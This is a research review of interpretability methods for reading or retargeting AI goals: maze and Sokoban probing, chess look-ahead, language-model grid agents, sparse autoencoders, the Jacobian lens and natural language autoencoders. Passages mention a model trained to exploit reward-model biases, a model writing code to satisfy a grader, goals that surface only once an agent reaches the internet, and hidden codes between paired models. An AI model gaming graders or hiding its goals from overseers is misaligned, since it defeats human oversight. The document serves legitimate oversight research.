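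An overseer can reasonably expect a capable network to have a recognisable concept of cheese, but assuming that its concept of fairness matches ours is riskier. These studies also examined how models represent text and images, not which representations agents use to choose their actions.

### Retargeting the search

If a system's goal is made of recognisable concepts, an overseer might be able to replace it as well as read it. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* as "Just Retarget the Search". The plan is to find the system's concept for the goal we want it to have, find the internal search process that picks its actions, and make that concept the target of the search.

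The plan relies on two assumptions described in *alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis*: the system already represents the abstractions humans care about, and it uses a general search procedure that someone can easily redirect to a different goal.

If the gem-seeking mouse worked this way, the overseer would look at the target of its search and find "yellow gem". Replacing that target with "diagonal line" would send the mouse to the line, and it would keep all its skill at navigating mazes. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem of getting a system to adopt the goal its developers intended in training. It would leave the outer alignment problem of choosing the right goal.

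Wentworth didn't consider the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He thought developers would probably have to build the target from the system's concepts rather than find it ready-made, and guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He also expected that they would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, so that a dangerous system with the wrong goal didn't emerge first.

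Wentworth explained in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that by "search" he meant any process that takes a goal from a broad class and returns a plan for achieving it. Many readers had taken the word to mean generating plans and checking each one. A person planning a shopping trip finds a free hour, picks a shop near wherever they'll be, and fills in the details later, without considering thousands of complete trips.

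He argues that training would produce such a process because hard problems break down into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to find one to Sacramento first, and the same procedure can do both if it accepts any destination. One reusable procedure also uses fewer parameters than many specialised ones, and training tends to favour compact solutions. This is plausible, but it is an argument about what training should favour rather than evidence of what it has produced. *Searching for Search* argues that researchers have very little idea which algorithms to expect in neural networks, and that even the meaning of "search" is unclear.

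### The exchange with Shah

In the comments on Wentworth's proposal, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called retargeting an interesting baseline but doubted that important systems would contain a retargetable search. A network that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't examine $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that decided which plans to consider would do most of the selecting, so changing the criterion for the final choice might accomplish little.

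Wentworth replied that good search algorithms already use heuristics, and that these often depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, the A* algorithm finds routes by first exploring those that look most promising, using an estimate of the remaining distance. In a maze, this estimate can be the straight-line distance to the destination, ignoring the walls. The same method works for any destination, so the heuristic would still be useful if the goal changed.

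Shah then distinguished two designs. If the whole system is one search with a single fixed goal, training would favour filling it with shortcuts specific to that goal. If the system instead calls on search as a subroutine, whatever sets the subroutine's goals makes the important decisions. Wentworth had something like the subroutine design in mind. He proposed to retarget only the "outermost call", the one that starts the whole process, leaving the system free to set subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could work this way and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail in that case. But he still expected systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

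They also disagreed about retargeting humans. Wentworth pointed to a colleague who had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, which suggests that people can direct their planning at almost any goal. He thought that someone with complete access to a brain could retarget it, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human, since most people act largely out of habit. Shah expected that retargeting a human wouldn't be easy.

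Another researcher, Mark Xu, raised the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with heuristics specialised for winning. If someone retargeted it to own as many pawns as possible, many of those heuristics and its table of solved endgames would be useless. The engine would have the new goal but might pursue it badly. This matters if retargeted systems have to compete with systems trained for their goals from the start.

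Weaker performance after retargeting doesn't matter to an overseer who only wants to read the goal, but Shah's point about heuristics still does. Suppose the mouse's heuristics suggest only routes that lead to yellow objects, and a search then picks the shortest. An overseer who found the search would read its target as "short route" and miss the preference for yellow. Subgoals could also mislead the overseer, who might read the route planner's target while it was Sacramento and never learn that the final destination was Seattle. One commenter also pointed out that some searches may be for facts, such as where a friend is, and have no goal in the relevant sense.

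Shah's other objection was that retargeting gains nothing from partial interpretability, whereas other safety proposals can use whatever is available. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and one can point to active neurons in the other as evidence that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such a partial finding, because it requires locating both the concept and the search.

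Wentworth agreed that these were the right points of disagreement but didn't answer this one in the exchange, though his original proposal contains a partial answer. If networks don't learn human-like concepts, interpretability may fail altogether, and many other proposals would suffer too. If a system has no general-purpose search, it may not be very dangerous. This second point is less convincing, because heuristics good enough for valuable work are presumably good enough to do damage. Another commenter suggested a better answer, which is that a developer who could detect a system's target but not edit it could still restart training with changes to avoid that target. Detecting a target is easier than editing it, and even a partial reading can justify stopping a system.

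### The pointer resolution problem

Suppose an 18th-century altruist asks whether animals have souls, to decide whether to eat meat. "Yes" and "no" are both poor answers, because the altruist probably cares about something like whether animals can suffer, but their concepts don't yet separate this from having a soul.

AI systems can have the same difficulty, because they learn concepts only as precisely as their training requires. If a developer retargets a system to a vague concept of "human wellbeing", it may behave well at first. As it learns more, the vague concept may split into several precise ones, such as how satisfied people say they are, how much pleasure they feel and how well their lives go. The original edit doesn't determine which of these the system will then pursue. This is the pointer resolution problem, and it can arise even if the developer knows exactly what they want,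 because the edit can only use concepts the system already has.

One proposed remedy is to include the desired target in the training signal at every step, so that training sharpens the relevant concept. This requires a good specification of the target, and training on a poor one could be dangerous. An overseer who only reads goals has a related problem, because "human wellbeing" might accurately label the concept today but poorly predict what the system will do after more training.

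### From existence to detection

The target information argument shows that information about the target exists in the system, but not that anyone can read it. A thermostat could, for example, contain no constant for its target temperature, only a table with an entry for each temperature from 0°C to 40°C: heat from 0 to 19, do nothing at 20, and cool from 21 to 40. It would behave just like a thermostat with a constant, but its target would appear only in the pattern of the entries. This table is small enough to read at a glance, but a trained network could spread its target over millions of weights in a similar way.

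The argument also guarantees only that the information is available when it affects a choice, which may be late. When the gem and the line share a corridor, the mouse needn't represent either until it reaches the fork. An agent might likewise have a goal that affects its actions only once it gains access to the internet. Until then, its activations may contain no trace of the goal, and the overseer would have to look for it in the weights. A system might also store a reference to its goal rather than the goal itself, like a courier carrying an address in a sealed envelope. Inspecting the courier before they open the envelope would reveal only that they intend to open it.

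The overseer also needs to recognise the right information. Proponents of the argument suggest looking for parts of a network that carry information about the target and are used to select actions. They concede that these criteria don't distinguish an objective from world knowledge, since a mouse's representation of the walls might meet both. They also had no method for locating action selection inside a network.

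Measuring the amount of information doesn't solve this. A network computes its activations $h$ from an input $x$, so for any concept $C$ that varies with the input,

$$I(C; h) \le I(C; x),$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. No activation can carry more information about the cheese's location than the original picture of the maze does. What might distinguish a concept that the network uses is that the network has put it into a convenient form, which is a question about usability rather than quantity.

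The researcher Arun Jose tried to find an agent's objective by comparing two versions of the agent. If two agents with different goals must differ internally, subtracting one's weights from the other's might reveal the goal. He trained an agent on one reward for a long time so that it would learn its environment thoroughly, then trained it further on a different reward in the same environment. Because the agent already understood the environment, the change in its weights might be mostly a change of objective.

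He tested this by reversing the change. If the weights were $\theta_A$ after the initial training and $\theta_B$ after the further training, the reversed model has weights

$$\theta^* = \theta_A - (\theta_B - \theta_A) = 2\theta_A - \theta_B.$$

If the difference represented the new objective, the reversed model might act to minimise the new reward. Subtracting the change also damages the model's general abilities, so Jose trained the model further to repair them. The retrained model had no visible tendency to minimise the new reward.

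Jose gives two main reasons for the failure. First, retraining probably directly alters the agent's rules for choosing moves, and it may also change which parts of the environment the network represents in detail. The comparison assumes instead that the agent works out its moves afresh from a stored objective and a model of the world, so that only the objective has to change. Second, there is no guarantee that weights and objectives are related linearly, as the reversal assumes, so an opposite change in the weights may not produce an opposite goal.

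He suggested retraining copies of the agent on many unrelated rewards and combining the changes, in the hope that the incidental changes would cancel out. That could help if the agent keeps its objective in roughly the same place whatever the reward. But Jose also points out that a small agent may have no such place, because its behaviour may come from a collection of rules triggered by different situations, with no separate representation of a goal.

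## Tests on small agents with a known goal

Proponents of the target information argument tested their ideas on three maze networks of the same design, because a researcher who moves the cheese in a maze knows exactly which change to look for inside the network. One network seeks cheese, one goes to the top right corner, and one is untrained, with random weights. Langosco and colleagues had trained the first two.

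The experimenters trained probes on most of the layers to predict the cheese's location. They expected the cheese-seeking network to score highest in the later layers, because only that network needs the location to choose its moves. It did, and it also scored highest in the middle layers. But even the untrained network beat the chance score of 0.5, because its layers transform the image while keeping some information about it. A score above chance is very weak evidence of a goal, since the untrained network doesn't have one.

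They then added a red gem to the cheese-seeking network's mazes. As they predicted, the middle and later layers tracked the cheese and the mouse but not the gem, which scored about as low as in the untrained network. The later layers easily tracked the mouse, which was even harder to locate in the original picture than the gem, so the difficulty of locating the gem there may not explain its low score.

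Finally, they used the scores as a crude goal detector. They recorded the network's activations in 1,500 mazes, found that the cheese scored higher than the gem, and correctly predicted that the mouse would go for the cheese. This worked because they already knew the two candidate goals. The method can't distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it. It also can't detect the goal "go to the top right", because probes could find that corner in all three networks.

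The experimenters had described probe scores as a proxy for mutual information. A reader objected that the raw picture always holds at least as much mutual information as the network's activations. The experimenters conceded the point and left open what the right measure was. The reader suggested that probes measure usable information, which is the information a simple classifier can extract. A phone book sorted by name and one sorted by number contain the same information, but the second makes it much easier to find out who just called. The objection doesn't undermine the comparison between networks, because all three received the same kind of picture. The gap in scores suggests that the cheese-seeking network puts the cheese's location into a more convenient form, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information.

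### Moving the cheese inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether a network uses its internal concepts by changing its activations. The network controls a mouse and was trained on mazes with cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top right corner. The researchers tried to predict which route it would take in about 5,000 mazes where the two diverge. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a formula using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so the mouse seems to respond to how near the cheese looks. The network has at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affects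 which one it pursues.

One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers visually identified 11 channels that were active where the cheese was, then replaced their activations with those from a different maze. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% figure is an important control because any swap might disturb a network. It also shows that the channels carry something besides the cheese's location.

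The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Their control was partial and worked best for places near the route to the top right. They measured it as the average per-step probability that the mouse would walk straight to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track cheese too.

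Another experiment used the difference between the network's activations for a maze with and without cheese as a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it did nothing.

These experiments show that the mouse's moves depend on the activations that track the cheese, which a probe can't show. They don't quite show that anyone has found the mouse's goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the edit may have removed information about where the cheese was and left the network's tendency to seek it intact.

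### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no model of the game's rules and no planning procedure. Before each move, the agent runs its three layers three times, in passes called ticks.

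Bush and colleagues began by guessing which concepts a planning agent would need. They settled on two for each square of the board. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

The answers depend on what the agent will do later, so no one can read them directly off the board. Probes trained on the agent's activations predicted them far better than probes trained on the raw board. This comparison addresses much of the mutual information objection, because it measures how much more usable the agent has made the information. Each probe saw only the 32 activations for one square and had 160 parameters, which is surely too few for it to solve the puzzle itself.

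When the researchers drew the predicted directions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly joined into routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew over successive ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five moves in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions more and more accurately.

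To test whether the agent follows this plan, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to a square on the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They ran it on 200 levels where the routes were the agent's own and 200 where they were a box's, and compared it with adding random directions of similar size.

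| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe direction | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe direction | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results varied a lot among random directions, but the probe directions did clearly better in every layer. In the illustrated examples, the decoded plan also switched to the long route. This is stronger evidence than the maze edits provide, because the researchers chose an entire route in advance and the agent followed it. An overseer could also use this kind of evidence by reading the plan to learn where the boxes are going before they get there, even without finding any representation of "solve the puzzle".

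Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another agent of the same design and read its plan without probes. In 59 of its 96 channels, activity at a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous move caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved. Erasing it in the other 37 caused a 10.5% drop. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing it in a random 37 of the 59 still caused a 41.3% drop.

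Taufeeque and colleagues also compared two ways of making the agent choose a different next move. Editing the channels for the agent's own path worked 53.2% of the time, while editing along a probe's direction worked 20.7% of the time. For the boxes' paths, the rates were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict an agent's behaviour well without reliably identifying what causes it.

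Their most interesting result is that the agent doesn't assign lower values to longer paths, even though training deducted 0.1 points for every step. It still usually takes the shorter path, because paths grow by a few squares per tick and the agent tends to follow the first one that connects a box with a target. By exploiting this, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two paths. They describe the agent as a mesa-optimiser whose learned values differ harmlessly from its training reward. An overseer who read only the values would miss the preference for short paths, because it comes from how the search works. Shah had raised much the same worry about heuristics.

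In both studies, the researchers did much of the work by hand. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI systems could do it instead. They gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but withheld the results and disabled web access. On average, the team rediscovered 8.33 of the original study's 11 findings. It did better at probing than at interventions and never discovered that the Sokoban agent plans from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, apparently because early on they chose unsuitable concepts to probe. This suggests that choosing the concepts is a large part of the difficulty, even when the agent's goal is known.

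### A plan that loses to habit

An agent's plan is useful to an overseer only if the agent follows it. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose neural network can choose a strong move without an external search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found thousands of positions in which this look-ahead works but the network plays a different move.

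Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the chess network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some middle layer, but another move ranked first by the end. The network still computed future moves in these puzzles. Probes could decode the player's next move in the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Cutting the connection that carries this information made the winning move less likely. Of these puzzles, 87.3% required a sacrifice, and the late layers favour safe moves. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

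The network's training objective didn't call for this caution in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates the network's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the winning move. More likely, the network learned caution because it works well in ordinary games, and applies it here too. An overseer who found the look-ahead and read its plan would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the sacrifice.

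### Language models in grids and games

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a close equivalent of the maze experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They wrote a grid as text, with one symbol per square, told the model to reach the square marked G, and asked for one move at a time. They then trained probes to predict whether each square held a wall, open space, the agent or the goal.

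On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe classified only 39.1% of squares correctly, compared with 75.7% for a small neural network, so the model doesn't seem to store its map linearly. The map is also imprecise, though the probe's best guess for the goal was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. After the model wrote out its reasoning, overall map accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, while accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. An overseer who wants to know the goal might therefore do better to probe the model before it reasons.

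Plans were harder to read. A decoder that predicted ten moves at once got the first five all correct 7.3% of the time, well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing but far too low to rely on. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) may explain why. The study probed language models' reasoning and found that their internal states mostly support the next step rather than a long-range plan.

On average, 57.9% of the model's poor moves were good moves on the map decoded from its activations. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many errors come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, and behaviour alone can't settle the question. But the true grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, and some poor moves will look good on an inaccurate map by chance.

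The model also sometimes picked up keys it did not need. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their map probes would not have revealed this behaviour, because they had no category for keys.

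The researchers took pairs of grids with different best moves and copied activations from one to the other. Copying at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying at every layer at once did change it, but when this is done for all the grid's symbols, it is close to showing the model a different grid. Probes can read the model's map at single layers, but no one has yet shown that the model's moves depend on what the probes read there.

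Other games give similar results. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes to read language models' beliefs about their opponents, then steered along the probes' directions. In repeated games, this brought the models' play closer to what fit the new belief in about 70% of trials, which the study describes as a weak influence. Random changes would presumably have the same effect in a fair share of trials. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), researchers could perfectly recover whose turn it was from the activations of a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game. But steering along the direction for whose turn it was never made the model move for the other player, at any of six layers or any strength tested.

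*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues for a stricter standard of evidence for planning: an internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word. A probe could probably decode the next several outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, because the sequence is predictable, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them. The Sokoban agent passes a test of this kind, but on current evidence the grid-world model doesn't.

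### What the small worlds provide

All these experiments took place in small worlds, where researchers could generate thousands of mazes or boards and change one object at a time. The target was also visible, as cheese in the picture or a G in the text. When the target was instead a fixed location, as with the top right corner, probing failed even in a maze.

The researchers also knew the goal, or at least had a short list of candidates. But even in a maze, the last thing a developer trained an agent to do may not be its whole goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to seek an object of one colour and shape, then retrained most of them on a second object. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. Each agent chose consistently enough that a single score per object predicted which of two it would reach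 more often in about 90% of new pairs. But the retrained agents kept some of their attraction to the first object's features. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines had followed colour.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that probing assumes someone can list the possible goals in advance. A mouse that goes to the cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. They conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. This conclusion seems too strong for the maze, where a researcher can swap the cheese for something else and see what the mouse does. But the list of possible swaps grows very quickly outside the maze.

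GPT-OSS-20B had all three advantages in the grid experiments because the prompt supplied them. A large language model in ordinary use often has none. It might be working on a codebase or advising someone about a divorce, where no one can change one object and leave everything else the same. Its target may not appear in the input at all, since an aim like "win the user's approval" has no location for a probe to find. The lack of a known goal is probably the most serious problem. In the maze, the experimenters could confirm their reading of the network by watching where the mouse went. With a language model, the developers know what they trained it to do, but they are still trying to find out what it is actually pursuing.

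## How the concepts in a language model are read

Suppose a user asks a language model for a program, and an overseer wants to know whether the model is trying to write a useful program or one that will satisfy an automatic grader. The overseer must first find out whether the model represents a grader. Five methods can help, and they differ in how much the overseer has to guess in advance.

| Method | Training objective | What the overseer gets | Typical error |
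|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Predict the labels for one named concept | A score for that concept | Picks up something that merely accompanies the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rebuild activations from a few dictionary items | A list of active features that someone has to label | Missing concepts and misleading labels |
| Jacobian lens | None; researchers calculate it from the model | A ranked list of words | Misses concepts that have no single word |
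| Natural language autoencoder | Rebuild activations from a text | A few short passages of English | Invented details |
| Activation oracle | Answer questions whose answers are known | An answer to the overseer's question | Confident guesses that echo the question |

### Linear probes

A linear probe turns an activation $h$ into the probability that one particular concept is present:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

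The direction $w$ has one weight for each number in the activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from texts with and without the concept, labels them, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. If $w$ is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and $b$ is −3, the activation (3, 1, 2) scores 3.4 − 3 = 0.4, which $\sigma$ converts to a probability of about 0.60. The activation (6, 1, 6) scores 5.4, which gives a probability above 0.99.

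Probes take little compute to run, and they are so simple that they have little capacity to compute a concept the model doesn't already represent. But the researcher has to name the concept first and find labelled examples of it, so one who has never thought of graders won't build a probe for them.

A probe can also be accurate without detecting the concept it was trained to detect. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 copies of the language model Qwen3-8B, each to keep one of five words secret. Probes identified a copy's word from its activations almost perfectly, even when the copy was answering an unrelated request. But examples from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data. As Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge, the probes may therefore have learned to recognise the copies rather than the words.

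### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), nobody has to name the concept before training. The network computes a strength $f_i \ge 0$ for each item in a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, and rebuilds the activation as $\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$. A common version of the training loss is

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises the total strength of the features used. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Suppose the network can rebuild an activation equally well from two features with strengths 3 and 1 or from ten features with strength 1 each. The penalty is $4\lambda$ for the two features and $10\lambda$ for the ten, so training favours using the two.

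A short description isn't necessarily intelligible. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that nothing in the training rewards features for being readable. A person or a language model has to label them afterwards, by looking at the inputs where a feature is most active, writing down what they have in common, and checking whether the label predicts where the feature will be active in new text. This check can't distinguish a label that describes what the feature does from one that describes something correlated with it. For example, a feature labelled "grader" might respond to any mention of a numerical score, and the error would go unnoticed until someone tested the label on other kinds of scores, such as football results.

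The dictionary also has gaps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that SAEs may miss concepts that are rare in their training data, or that a model has pieced together from many documents. They examined a model trained to exploit the biases of its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Their SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. The absence of a grader feature in the dictionary is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no concept of a grader.

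### The Jacobian lens

A language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word) by multiplying its final-layer activation by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, an older method, applies the same matrix to a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer. This works reasonably well in late layers but badly in earlier ones, because those layers represent information in a different form.

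The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, corrects for the difference. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is a short account of the work, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the method in full. For each layer $\ell$ of a network with $L$ layers, the researchers calculate

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t \le t'}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}.$$

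The derivative is a grid of numbers. It records how much each entry of the final-layer activation at position $t'$ would change after a tiny change to each entry of the middle-layer activation at position $t$. The researchers average these grids over pairs of positions, where $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later, and over 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, they multiply it by the average and then apply the model's usual output step:

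$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Here, norm is the rescaling the model always performs before its output, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

Averaging over prompts is needed because a derivative from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to talk about a concept with the particular use that prompt makes of it. The average keeps mostly the general tendency. Including later positions also helps. After "Michael Jordan", a model may well have retrieved "basketball", which is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up soon.

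In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. The model wrote only the copied sentence. The lens might therefore show "test" or "score" while the model is writing the program, even if the model writes nothing but code.

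*Verbalizable Representations* also compares the method with the tuned lens, which fits a linear map from each layer to the model's eventual output. The tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and show the answer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, suggests that this is because a fitted map captures everything that usually follows from a thought about basketball, for example, including ideas the model hasn't reached yet. A derivative measures only the effect of a slight increase in "basketball", which is too small to trigger much further processing. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged derivative to the best possible linear readout, and works out how nonlinear processing and unusual distributions of activations make the two differ.

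The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. If a model splits numbers into digits, it may have a direction for twenty-two that the lens can't show. The reviewer's team saw how much the readout depends on vocabulary when they built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases. On ambiguous lines of text, the lens showed single tokens meaning "what does it mean", which an English vocabulary would be unlikely to contain. Readouts are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Even where they are coherent, the few words that appear strongly active typically account for less than a tenth of the variation in an activation.

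The lens works almost as well with ten prompts as with 1,000. The reviewer expected it to produce false positives, and thought it was clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less clearly so for confirming them. One reader then tested a released lens on a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, against 0.690 for a method that only counted words in the transcript, and the gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. On control inputs with nothing to detect, the lens stayed near chance, so the expected false positives didn't appear in that test. The reviewer also saw a more specific problem for the grader question, because a word like "reward" is ambiguous on its own.

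### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences, so it can express "a grader that checks only the output format" where the Jacobian lens might return "grader" and "format". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two modified copies of the model being studied.

The first copy is the activation verbaliser, AV. A language model normally begins by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers use a fixed prompt to ask the verbaliser for a description, and replace one token's embedding with the activation $h$, suitably rescaled. The verbaliser then writes a text $z$, usually four or five short passages.

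The second copy is the activation reconstructor, AR. It contains only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads $z$ and nothing else, and the researchers convert its activation at the last token into a guess at the original, $\text{AR}(z)$. They train the pair to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

the average squared distance between the original activation and the guess, after scaling every activation to length 1. If $h$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the guess is (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

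The researchers train the reconstructor by ordinary regression, which works because its output changes smoothly with its weights. The verbaliser's output is words drawn at random, which do not change smoothly, so they train it by reinforcement learning. For each activation $h$, the verbaliser writes several texts, and each text $z$ receives a reward of $-\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$. If a text about passing hidden tests leads to an error of 0.2 and one about a recipe leads to 0.6, the update makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Both copies are updated at every step, each with the other held fixed.

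This doesn't work with an unmodified model, which wasn't trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding and writes nonsense when given one. So the researchers began with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists.

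The fraction of variance explained measures progress by comparing the NLA's loss with the error from always guessing the average activation. If that error is 0.5 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models studied.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The warm start gives the verbaliser a readable style, and a penalty for drifting from that style helps preserve it. But during the warm start, the verbaliser learns to describe activations from another model's guesses about what they might contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

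NLAs take a lot of computation to train and use. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Reading each activation then takes about 500 tokens of text, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### What the descriptions get right

Given a passage about Korean history, one NLA described a reference to a particular royal chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to extract checkable claims from NLA texts and compare them with the original input. A substantial share of the claims were false, though most of the false ones, like the one about the chronicle, were related to the subject. Claims about themes, such as "Korean historical records", were true more often than claims about names or quotations.

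The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and found that claims that recurred from one token to the next were more likely to be true. This makes sense if the activations share a theme while the verbaliser adds different false details each time. An overseer should therefore give more weight to "someone will check this code" if it appears at 20 positions than to a very specific remark about a grader that appears at only one.

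Deleting a true claim from a text usually damaged the reconstructor's output more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

The two copies might also develop a hidden code. For example, the verbaliser could use the order of its points to pass on information that no human reader would notice. To test this, the researchers shuffled the points, paraphrased the texts and translated them into French. Reconstruction from the altered texts was only slightly worse, and the gap didn't widen during training. This is good evidence that the information is mostly in the meaning of the text, not its exact form.

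More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated their method on three open models and found that the rate went up.

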